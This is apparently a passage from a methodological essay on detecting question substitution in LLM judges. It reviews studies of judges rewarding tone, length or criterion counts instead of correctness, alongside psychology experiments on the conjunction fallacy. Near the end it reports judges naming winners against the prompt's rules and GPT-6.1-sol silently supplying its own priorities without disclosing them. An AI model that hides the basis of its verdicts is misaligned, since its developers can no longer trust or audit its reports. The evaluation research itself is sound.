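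The correction matters much more in Contreras's data. One of the questions was how much unrequested material a response contained, such as disclaimers and offers of further help, and length is an obvious proxy for that. The LLM judges' ratings correlated .87 with word count, while people's ratings correlated .44 with word count and .53 with the judges' ratings. Without the correction, taking the human ratings as G gives a benchmark of only .23, which would suggest that the judges rated length instead. The human averages had a reliability of .31, and dividing by that raises the benchmark to .75. With only 25 models, the gap between .75 and .87 could easily be due to chance.

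This method doesn't work if the errors in G are biased towards the proxy. If the pharmacists also favoured confident answers, r(H,G), and therefore the benchmark, would be too high, and the test could miss a real substitution.

### Narrow ranges and ceilings

A correlation also shrinks when the scores hardly vary. Suppose the tester had collected answers whose confidence varied only half as much. If the judge treated them as before, its r(T,H) would be:

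(.80 × .5) ÷ √(1 − .80² + .80² × .5²) = .55

The judge still relies on tone as much as before, but the tester has given tone less chance to affect the judgments. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), a study using Japan's national school tests, found a near-zero correlation between the accuracy figures that people and GPT-4o gave to various models' open-ended Japanese answers. The researchers suspect this is because the human figures fell in a narrow range near 25% and there were only four such questions. We can learn almost nothing about the judge from a result like that.

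Ceiling effects cause a similar problem. If most answers already get full marks, a confident tone can't raise their scores. Items that are too easy also leave no errors to explain. The tester should check the spread of all three sets of scores, and how many scores are at the maximum, before interpreting a low correlation.

### Judges that substitute only sometimes

A judge may check easy answers properly but rely on tone for hard ones. Suppose its score equals the reference score on a random half of the items and the confidence score on the other half. With r(H,G) = .30, the judge's score correlates .65 with both H and G (.5 + .5 × .30). But a judge that gives tone and correctness equal weight on every item, with the right amount of random noise, produces the same three correlations.

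The tester can use individual scores on conflict items to tell whether the judge switches between the two questions or blends them. If it switches, its scores for confident wrong answers should form a high cluster and a low one, whereas if it blends, most should fall in the middle. With yes-or-no verdicts, the tester can instead compare error rates by topic or difficulty, or look for items on which the judge fails in every run, as Jev did on nine of its 30 scenarios.

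Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many situations, and that variation between them matters more than the average effect. This is good advice for checking whether an effect depends on a quirk of one item, though a correlation over ten items is still imprecise. The advice is also a reason to plot every item before averaging.

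### A reliable judge can be answering the wrong question

Developers sometimes report a reliability coefficient as evidence that a judge works. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points, and Zhu analysed the 180 answers for which it gave usable verdicts. Zhu had built the answers from the points, and so knew exactly which verdicts were correct.

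One common coefficient, KR-20, measures how far a test's yes-or-no items vary together. For K points per answer:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × [1 − (sum of the variances of the K points ÷ variance of the total scores)]

KR-20 was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so a value of .52 was not evidence of a mediocre judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Judges with very different error rates could also get similar values. One with a 10% error rate scored .451, and one with a 20% error rate scored .457 on a more varied set of answers.

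Substitution can even raise the coefficient. A judge might tick all ten points when an answer sounds confident and none when it doesn't, without checking any of them. Its ten verdicts on each answer would always agree, so its KR-20 would be 1, the maximum.

Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the reference answers as well, and reporting the judge's errors directly so that a developer can see what to fix. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 points on the lists accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors.

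The same caution applies to the reliabilities in the noise correction, because repeating one prompt measures only the noise between runs. In an early pilot, Zhu's judge gave identical scores twice, which would make its reliability 1 however bad the scores were. Varying the wording of the question gives a more realistic estimate, though Zhu's simulations suggest that three wordings are too few for a precise one.

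### What to report, and when to call a result positive

A report of a two-question test should include:

- the exact wording of both questions, the settings, and the number of runs per item;
- the number of items and of independent source answers, the spread of T, H and G, and the share of scores at the top of the scale;
- the three correlations for single items, the benchmark, and the excess with its bootstrap interval;
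- the partial correlations and regression weights;
- the reliabilities of T, H and G, how the tester measured them, and the uncorrected results beside any corrected ones;
- the number of approvals in each of the four cells, with error rates by topic or criterion;
- the value of any reliability coefficient on the reference answers as well as on the judge's.

The tester also needs to decide in advance how large an excess over the benchmark matters. Zero is a poor threshold because the reference answers are never perfect, and in a large enough test even a trivial flaw in them will produce a statistically significant result. A margin of .10 is a reasonable default. For borderline answers, it corresponds to approving confident versions about eight percentage points more often than hesitant ones.

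The result is **positive** if the whole interval for the excess is above the margin after correcting the benchmark for errors in G, and the judge's errors lean towards the proxy in both conflict cells. The second condition excludes a judge like GPT-4o, which in the EMBER results marked down hesitant answers but didn't favour confident wrong ones. The invented judge meets both conditions. Its weight of .23 on correctness shows that the target question still had some effect on its judgments, so the tester should report the weights alongside the verdict.

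A result is **negative** if the whole interval is below the margin, the judge's answers to the proxy question were reliable, and both tone and correctness varied enough to matter. Failing to reach significance isn't enough. Even if the estimated excess is exactly zero, getting the whole interval below .10 takes around 300 to 400 items, so small tests can't rule out weak substitution, though they can find strong substitution.

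Any other result is **undecided**. Contreras shows how to report such a result, in a related test of whether one common factor could explain three sets of ratings. If it could, the correlation between two of the sets should have been at least .32, the product of the other two correlations, but it was .18. The bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −.36 to +.07, and Contreras called the pattern "suggestive, not established".

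## Ruling out other explanations

Several things besides question substitution would produce a positive result in the two-question test. The hypothetical judge of drug-dose answers might take "correct" to mean something broader, such as "well put". It might understand the question but treat a confident tone as evidence about a dose it can't check. It might form one overall impression of each answer and give it in reply to both questions. Or the pharmacists who supplied the reference scores might favour confident answers themselves, so a judge trained to agree with them would too.

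The right fix depends on the explanation. A developer could reword the prompt to fix the first problem, but would have to replace the labels to fix the last.

### The dispute over "probable"

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people who get the Linda problem wrong understood the question differently. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible", "believable" and "supported by the evidence at hand". The conjunction rule applies only to mathematical probability, so someone who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" can reasonably rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller".

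Hertwig and Gigerenzer also explain why people might choose such a meaning. They take from the philosopher Paul Grice the idea that listeners usually assume a speaker tells them things for a reason. Anyone who applies the conjunction rule can ignore the description of Linda, so people who assume the description matters will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students at the University of Munich rank the statements about Linda, then explain the task to an imaginary person who didn't know the German word for probability. They wanted to find out what the students took the word to mean. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase. Only 7 of the whole group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase was "possibility".

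Kahneman replies in his Nobel lecture that educated people are very unlikely to have a concept of probability that coincides exactly with similarity. He compares their errors on the Linda problem to a visual illusion in which one of two identical drawn horses looks larger because it seems further away. People asked for the horses' sizes on the page are misled by how large they seem in the scene, even though they know the difference. He allows that a different reading of the question may explain some results, such as the match between the answers about basketball games.

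The paraphrases partly support Kahneman, since at most 7 of the 32 non-mathematical ones had anything to do with resemblance. But Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation doesn't require "probable" to mean "similar", because someone could take it to mean "plausible" and then judge plausibility by how well the description fits, which would produce the same rankings. A bigger problem for their study is that the students ranked the statements before paraphrasing the word, so they may have chosen a meaning that suited their ranking.

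In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out misreadings of the word "probability" by leaving it out. They told students that someone would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. The students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared in successive rolls. The two main options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second contains the first, so it can't win unless the first wins too, but its higher share of greens makes it look more typical of the die. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR, as did 62% of those who imagined playing.

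Hertwig and Gigerenzer answer that the students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order. The chances would then be:

one green in five rolls: 5 × (2/3) × (1/3)⁴ = .041

two greens in six rolls: 15 × (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴ = .082

On that reading, the longer sequence really is the better bet.

A bet on Linda avoids this complication, and its result partly supports both sides. When Tversky and Kahneman offered students $10 for betting on the right statement, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, compared with 85% who had judged that statement more probable in the same format. Removing the word "probable" therefore reduced the error, but more than half of the students still made the worse bet.

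The errors nearly disappeared when Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman, who had found a similar drop on a different problem, thought that mentioning a definite number of people helps respondents see that one group contains the other.

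Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested that explanation. When they said Linda was picked at random from the 200 women and asked for the probability that she was a bank teller, 67% of participants broke the rule. When they asked "how many" without giving a total, only 16% did. The wording of the question therefore mattered more than the stated total. However, "how many" may prompt people to think about groups and their members, which would improve their reasoning rather than change what they take the question to mean. Different readings of the question probably explain some of the errors on the Linda problem, but the bets suggest that they don't explain all of them.

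### How does the judge understand the question?

A tester can also ask the model to paraphrase the target question, preferably in a fresh conversation so that an earlier verdict doesn't bias the paraphrase. If the model paraphrases "Is this answer correct?" as "Is this answer accurate, clear and well presented?", the prompt is ambiguous, and a judge that rewards a confident tone may be following its instructions.

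A good paraphrase is less informative because it shows that the model can produce the right definition, but not that its verdicts depend on that definition. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o for the base rate for Adam's field, it gave a sensible one, but then failed to use it when estimating a probability.

Easy cases are a better test of understanding. Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, and 72% thought that he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. These people may have taken "lose the first set" to mean that he would lose the match as well. To check this, Tversky and Kahneman showed 56 other people the set-by-set results of imaginary matches and asked which predictions each result fitted. Nearly all of them said that a match Borg won after losing the first set fitted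 both predictions, so they had understood the statements in the ordinary way.

A tester could give a judge the statements "2 + 2 is definitely 5" and "I'm not sure, but I think 2 + 2 is 4". If the judge rejects the first and approves the second, it can distinguish correctness from confidence, so its errors on drug doses are unlikely to come from a different understanding of "correct".

The tester can also rule out the broader meaning by rewording the question, for example as "Would a pharmacist who looked up this dose find the same number?" If the verdicts still follow tone, ambiguity probably wasn't the cause. If they no longer do, the original question may have been ambiguous, or the new wording may have led the judge to check the dose. Either way, the developer has a better prompt.

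### When tone is a good clue

Kahneman uses blur to show how a generally useful clue can cause errors. Distant mountains look blurred, so people who rely on blur to judge distance will overestimate it on hazy days. But they may still be trying to answer the question about distance.

Tone can also be a good clue to correctness. In Sadi and colleagues' data, about 60% of unhedged answers were correct, compared with 36% of hedged ones. A judge with no other information should therefore give an unhedged answer a .60 probability of being correct and a hedged one .36. If it gives .95 and .10 instead, it is relying on tone far too heavily. A partial correlation doesn't show how much a judge with limited information should rely on tone.

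The tester can settle this by making the clue uninformative and telling the judge so. Kahneman notes that people can see whether a day is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly don't. For a model judge, the prompt could say, "An editor chose the tone of each answer by tossing a coin." A judge that was using tone as evidence should now ignore it.

Putting the right answer in the prompt also removes the judge's need to use tone as a clue to the facts. In the EMBER test, GPT-4o had a reference answer and still became much less accurate on correct answers when they were worded hesitantly. But it might have taken "correct" to require a firm commitment, so this result doesn't rule out that GPT-4o understood the question differently.

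### One impression behind both answers

Kahneman attributed the similar rankings of the 37 public causes to people's emotional reactions. If he is right, the answers to all four questions came from those reactions, so a match between any two of the questions doesn't mean that one replaced the other.

A judge of drug-dose answers might rate a well-written answer as both more confident and more correct. To check for this, the tester can measure tone without asking the judge, for instance by counting hedges or by having an editor make answers sound confident or hesitant. If the judge's correctness scores rise with its own confidence ratings but hardly change with the edited tone, something other than tone is probably affecting both. The tester can then edit other features, such as fluency, to look for it.

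Asking an irrelevant question, such as whether the answer sounds friendly, also helps. If the correctness scores match the friendliness scores as closely as they match the confidence scores, a halo effect like the one in Sunkavalli's essay scores is more likely than a specific substitution.

### Changing one thing at a time

Editing the input tests what caused a verdict more directly than correlations do. Suppose a judge marks "It is definitely 51" as a correct answer to "What is the smallest prime above 50?" The table shows what should happen to that verdict if the tester makes one change at a time.

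| Change | Judge that now checks correctness | Judge that goes by confidence | Judge that always says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tone hesitant, keep 51 | No | No | Yes |
| Replace 51 with 53, keep the tone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask "Is this answer wrong?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the teacher's question | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |

This wrong answer is a poor place to start, because the first two edits turn a conflict item into an ordinary one. A correct, confident answer works better. All three judges say yes to "It is definitely 53", and each edit then creates a conflict:

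| Change | Judge that checks correctness | Judge that goes by confidence | Judge that always says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tone hesitant, keep 53 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replace 53 with 51, keep the tone | No | Yes | Yes |

The first edit changes the proxy and holds the target fixed, and the second does the reverse. A tester needs both edits, just as the two-question test needs both kinds of conflict item.

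Asking whether an answer is wrong, instead of whether it is correct, mainly catches judges that ignore the question. If the correct answer is 53 and the response is "It is definitely 53", a judge that reports confidence whatever the question is will say yes. But a judge that treats confidence as a sign that an answer isn't wrong will say no, just like a judge that checks the number.

Deleting part of the input shows whether the judge's verdicts depend on it. Nobody can tell whether "It is definitely 53" is correct without knowing the question, so a judge that gives the same verdicts without the questions can't be checking correctness. Testers can also use this method on reward models.

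Tversky and Kahneman made similar changes in their experiments with people. When they removed Linda's description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman suspected the link between age and heart attacks caused this, so they gave the two attributes to different men. Only 29% then thought it more likely that Mr. F had had a heart attack and Mr. G was over 55 than that Mr. F had had a heart attack.

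If changing only the tone changes the verdict, a third impression unrelated to tone can't be the whole explanation. But the judge could still be using tone as a clue, because the prompt doesn't mention that an editor changed it. To rule that out, the tester still needs to include the line about the coin toss or a reference answer in the prompt.

### Edits that should change the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven LLM judges with both kinds of edit. The target question was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They measured two things:

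S = share of edits that shouldn't matter after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of edits that should matter after which the verdict changes

Neither S nor R is very informative alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

Some of the edits that should matter widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others strengthened the claim, for example by changing "may reduce" to "reduces". The edits that shouldn't matter changed the formatting, clause order or formality. One model wrote the edits and another checked them, but three people decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. By majority vote, they kept 246 of the 288 edits that should matter and 96 of the 190 that shouldn't.

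On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't matter (S) and changed it after only 31.9% of those that should (R). S is high partly because Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and chose each judge's cut-off so that S would be at least 90%. Their finding is that R was low at that level of stability.

R ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength (38.3% versus 26.2% on average). They detected missing hedges least often, changing their verdict only 21.0% of the time. Most of the seven are small or inexpensive models, so stronger judges may do better.

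The hedge result also shows that edits have to be designed for the question being asked. Adding "I think" to a drug dose doesn't change the dose, so it is a fair way to change the proxy when the question is whether the dose is right. But the hedge is part of the target if the question is whether a claim is overstated. Chen and colleagues originally listed added hedges among the edits that shouldn't matter, and removed them when they noticed the contradiction.

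They also excluded two kinds of edit that made sentences longer, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed. So the 94.5% figure does not measure how the judges respond to padding.

Several planned parts of the study are missing. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, but their results section lists the experiment on this as not measured. They also did not build the blindly labelled set that would show how much existing labels inflate a judge's accuracy, or test whether repeated votes and panels of judges raise S without raising R. They chose claims from four domains but do not report results for each domain separately.

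### Reversing the criterion or the response

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to judge whether responses in medical conversations met criteria written by clinicians.

In one experiment, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. In the other, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion and the response stayed the same. Those responses came from the models Gemma and Llama.

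| Judge's two verdicts | Response reversed | Criterion reversed, Gemma | Criterion reversed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 37.7% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Changed in the wrong direction | 17.8% | – | – |
| "Satisfied" both times | 21.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 22.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The dashes are there because any change counted as expected when the criterion was reversed.

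A judge that tossed a coin for each response would change its verdict as expected 25% of the time, so 37.7% is not much better than guessing. Based on the counts, the judge gave the correct verdict on 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 60% of those meant to violate it. Some of the apparent errors may be Mistral-7B's rather than the judge's, because a correct verdict would look wrong if the response didn't do what it was meant to do. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but they don't report how often independent raters agreed with the intended labels.

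A reversed criterion can be the opposite of the original without being its exact negation, and then the correct verdict doesn't have to change. For example, a response that never mentions aspirin violates both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", so a good judge would say "violated" both times. The verdict would have to change if the reversed criterion were "does not recommend aspirin". Pairs of opposites could pass a check that the meaning had been reversed, and they might account for some of the many double violations.

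Bagaria and colleagues write that the problem is not due to model capacity, but they tested only one judge, and developers now have much more capable ones. Their figures are good evidence that this judge was unreliable on these items, but weak evidence about current graders.

### What an unchanged verdict can show

Suppose two answers are identical except that one gives a dose of 5 mg and the other 50 mg, and only one dose is right. If a judge approves both, its verdict didn't depend on the dose. In that sense the judge didn't answer the target question, whatever it did instead.

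The unchanged verdict doesn't show what the judge based it on. The judge may have relied on the confident tone, which is the same in both answers, or on their length or layout. It may approve everything. It may also have tried to recall the right dose and failed, which would be ignorance rather than substitution. To find out which question the judge answered, the tester has to change the possible proxies one at a time and see which change shifts the verdict in the predicted direction.

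Chen and colleagues' seven judges were not simply grading length, since the correlation between a sentence's length and its score ranged from .025 to .114 across the judges. Chen and colleagues did not ask the judges a proxy question, however, and did not identify what they responded to instead. In Bagaria and colleagues' criterion experiment, the many double violations look more like a general tendency to answer no than like answers to any particular proxy question.

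### When the labels follow surface features

The remaining explanation is that the reference labels are at fault. If people preferred longer answers when they labelled a test set, a judge that relies on length will match their labels and appear to be answering the target question. A judge trained on those labels will learn to favour length by doing exactly what the training rewards.

Testers can look for this with a partial-input baseline, a simple model that sees too little of each item to answer the target question. The idea comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" contradicts "Nobody is making music". Chen and colleagues trace their method to two 2018 papers, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural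 Language Inference*, which showed that a classifier could often predict the label from the second sentence alone. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using words like "nobody" more often in contradictions.

Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features of responses, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. They then tested how well these predicted the labels in public sets that researchers use to evaluate judges and reward models. Given pairs of responses, the classifiers picked the preferred one this often:

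| Label set | Correct choices from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Chen and colleagues report a range of 55% to 67% for five sets in their abstract, but responses in the fifth, HelpSteer2, are rated individually, and there is no figure for pairs. RM-Bench probably does best because its builders wrote every response in several styles.

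Correcting for one shortcut can introduce another. RewardBench was designed to keep reward models from scoring well by preferring long responses, but the preferred response is shorter in 59.7% of pairs in the released set, so a model can beat chance by preferring short responses.

These results show that modest agreement with the labels is weak evidence that a judge answers the target question. A judge that agrees with 70% of the MT-Bench votes does barely better than a classifier that can't assess the content. The results don't show that the labels are wrong, because better responses may differ in length or formatting.

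The comparison is a little unfair to LLM judges, since the classifiers learned from each set's own labels. Most of the sets use labels too different for a classifier trained on one to be tested on another. Chen and colleagues could try this in two cases, and performance fell sharply in both. Much of what the classifiers had learned therefore applied to only one set. A judge that had never seen that set's labels couldn't exploit it, though a reward model trained on similar labels might.

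Bagaria and colleagues used a partial-input baseline to predict a judge's verdicts instead of reference labels. They gave the classifier only the criterion, not the conversation or the response. Its accuracy was between 80% and 88% when satisfied and violated criteria counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. But some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion. To see how much of the predictability comes from the judge, a tester could train the same classifier on doctors' verdicts about the same responses and compare the two accuracies.

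## Testing language models that grade answers

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, appear to have been the first to test whether LLM judges can distinguish between grading criteria. They had noticed that when GPT-3.5 scored news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the article, its scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with experts' scores for a different criterion than with their scores for the same one. Its scores on the four criteria were also more alike than the experts' were.

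The researchers damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways. Each edit targeted one quality and left unrelated ones alone. Misspelled words, for example, make the grammar worse but don't make a summary contradict its source. Forty people checked a sample of the edits, and when they had detailed definitions of the criteria, their judgments matched the intended effects 94.4% of the time.

GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria. The table shows how many points its average score fell for four of the edits and four of the criteria.

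| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Agreement with the source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences out of order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The coherence scores fit the pattern expected from question substitution. They barely changed when the sentences were out of order, which is a fault in coherence, but fell by more than a point when words were misspelled, even though spelling isn't part of coherence.

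The results don't point to one particular proxy question, though. Contradicting the source lowered the scores on all 11 criteria by at least 2.5 points, so GPT-3.5 may have been reporting a general impression of the text. When Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, bad grammar and contradictions still strongly affected the scores, which gives this explanation some support. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 responded more to the edits that should have mattered, but also more to some that shouldn't have.

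Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe this as a problem of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one thing shouldn't also track something else. They cite later experiments by Feuer and colleagues, who also found that judges confuse criteria and give some much more weight than others.

Developers have mostly responded by separating the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, sends each criterion in its own request, as Rao and Callison-Burch did in their main runs. Separate requests can reduce halo, but GPT-3.5 made the errors in the table while scoring one criterion at a time. A judge can also seem to ignore its only criterion, as Bagaria and colleagues found when they reversed the criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that detailed rubrics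 make judges more accurate on standard items but less accurate on items designed to mislead them.

### How much overlap is too much?

People who write clearly often argue well, so even a perfect judge's scores on separate criteria would correlate. A tester needs human scores to know how much correlation to expect, and Sunkavalli's essay audit shows that comparing a model's scores with human ones can easily go wrong.

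Before collecting data, Sunkavalli registered a plan to compare halo in LLM judges and trained human raters. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian essays, and their average halo correlation was .264. The Brazilian data didn't identify individual human raters, so the human figure of .148 came from American school essays that two trained raters had scored on several traits. The difference of .116 was just above the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance, which suggested that the judges had more halo than people.

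But the judges and the people had graded different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. The human average also combined two sets of essays, one with halo between .00 and .07 and the other with halo of about .26.

Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and calculated everyone's halo in a single analysis:

| Essay set | Range across judges | Median judge | The two human raters |
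|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

Now the judges had less halo than the people. Sunkavalli doesn't treat this as final, because the second comparison wasn't in the original plan and came after the first result was known. The human figures also depended heavily on whether the analysis included the judges. The same raters' halo was between .00 and .26 without the judges and between .36 and .59 with them.

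A correlation of .60 between a judge's scores for correctness and clarity means little by itself, and comparing it with a human figure from another study could be misleading. For a sound comparison, people need to score the same answers on the same criteria, and the tester needs to analyse both sets of scores together. Even then, the comparison shows only whether the judge is worse than people, who may be substituting questions themselves.

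### Predicting verdicts from separate answers

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and asked which response in each pair was better. In separate requests, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes that might explain the verdict, such as correctness, verbosity and empathy. They asked every attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million requests. They counted an attribute answer only if the judge chose the same response both times.

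They then used logistic regression to predict each judge's verdicts from its attribute answers:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in response A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of an attribute, and b allows for a general tendency to choose A or B.

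Suppose a judge's weights are 2 for detail and 1 for correctness, and the other terms are zero. If A is more correct but B is more detailed, z is 1 − 2 = −1, and the judge has a 27% chance of choosing A.

The main analysis covered 19 judges. It excluded the two smallest models because they chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time. On average, the equation correctly predicted about 82% of verdicts that hadn't been used to fit it, with a range of 72% to 87% across judges.

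The weights were also stable. When Cao and colleagues fitted them separately on two halves of the data, the estimated reliability was between .911 and .986 for every judge. The weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of only .609. For example, Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the judges differed because they saw different qualities in the responses. They replaced each judge's attribute answers with the majority's and fitted the weights again. The predictions were almost as accurate as before (.820 compared with .822), and the correlation between judges' weights was .575. The judges' priorities therefore seem to differ even when the attribute answers are the same.

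When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. In one case, 8 judges chose the first of two home-workout plans and 11 chose the second. All 19 judged the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer judged the first more insightful.

However, the 85.9% covers only comparisons on which both judges gave consistent answers, about 22% of the total for these pairs. It falls to 83.6% with all 21 judges included, and to 69.5% for the main 19 if each attribute question is asked only once. The overall verdicts didn't go through the same consistency check. When Cao and colleagues used a single answer to each question, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7%. So the judges agree about attributes mainly when each answers consistently.

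When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more verbose 96.2% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.3% of the time. Judges can agree and still be wrong, but this suggests that length is an easier question for these models than factual accuracy, and therefore a plausible proxy.

### When a heavy weight is substitution

A large weight on detail doesn't show that a judge substituted one question for another. Cao and colleagues asked which response was better overall, and a judge that weights detail heavily has answered that question by its own criteria. The same weight would be evidence of substitution if the prompt had asked which response had the correct final answer, because extra detail doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

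A tester could use the attribute answers to run a proper two-question test. The tester would take pairs in which only one response is correct, treat the judge's answer about correctness as T and its answer about verbosity as H, and compare both with the known right answer.

Choosing a few proxies in advance would be safer than looking for large weights among all 87. Detail, elaboration, informativeness and verbosity overlap so much that the regression may divide one preference among them almost arbitrarily. Cao and colleagues also say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not how the judge reaches its verdict.

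### Changing the weights

If a judge assesses individual attributes well but gives them the wrong weights, a developer can combine its answers differently without retraining the model. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to three quarters of each dataset's reference labels and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

With only 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four models that Cao and colleagues compared, but fine-tuning was better on three of the four when both methods used all the training labels.

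Using all 87 attributes takes 174 requests for each pair of responses, but most of the benefit came from a few of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, agreement rose from 70.79% before reweighting to 73.26% with the six most important attributes and 74.29% with all 87. Once a developer has chosen the six, each pair needs only 12 requests. Putting the same six attributes in the prompt as a rubric worked about as well as reweighting for this model, but less well for the other three models.

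This repair works only if the labels are good. In the Nectar dataset, the more verbose response matches the reference label 79% of the time, so weights fitted to it would probably reward length. In the PPE Best-of-K dataset, it matches only 27% of the time. Some of the average improvement came from RM-Bench, where differences in style made the labels in this sample easy to predict. Without RM-Bench, the average improvement was 3.99 points instead of 5.49.

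Reweighting also can't correct a judge's answers about individual attributes. If a judge assesses tone when asked about correctness, giving correctness more weight will also increase the influence of tone. A developer should therefore run the two-question test on the most important attributes before changing their weights.

### When the rubric doesn't decide

Sometimes a rubric doesn't determine a winner. Suppose one travel answer gives two options with prices, while another recommends a single option in fewer words. If the rubric's criteria include both completeness and brevity but it doesn't rank them, a judge can't choose a winner without adding a rule of its own.

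In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested what model judges do when a rubric doesn't determine which of two responses is better. They told six open-weight models which response did better on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to read the responses. The models answered without a reasoning step. Under the prompt's rules, a response won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the models had to answer that the result was undetermined, and they could not choose the response that won more criteria.

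All six models correctly judged all 2,855 pairs in which one response clearly won or the two were equal. On the other 1,345 pairs, where the right answer was "undetermined", they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the two responses to see which choices stayed the same. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same, and all of them favoured the response that had won more criteria. In these cases, the models gave the answer to an easier question that the prompt had told them not to use. The items are true conflict items, and a tester can calculate the proxy answer by counting the criteria each response won.

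The 577 stable choices were only about a quarter of the 2,233 winners the models picked in the original order. GLM-4-9B picked nearly half of those winners, and about 70% of its choices depended on the response's position. Counting criteria therefore explains the stable errors but not most errors.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which had to read the responses and judge the criteria itself, never broke it in 400 attempts.

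When Pan and colleagues didn't specify how to weigh the criteria, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts and made 119 of those choices without mentioning an assumption. I wouldn't call this question substitution, because the prompt left the choice open. But developers would see a clear winner without knowing that the model had supplied its own priorities. They can avoid this by stating the priorities or accepting "undetermined" as an answer. *Autorubric* similarly lets a judge mark a criterion as one it can't assess.

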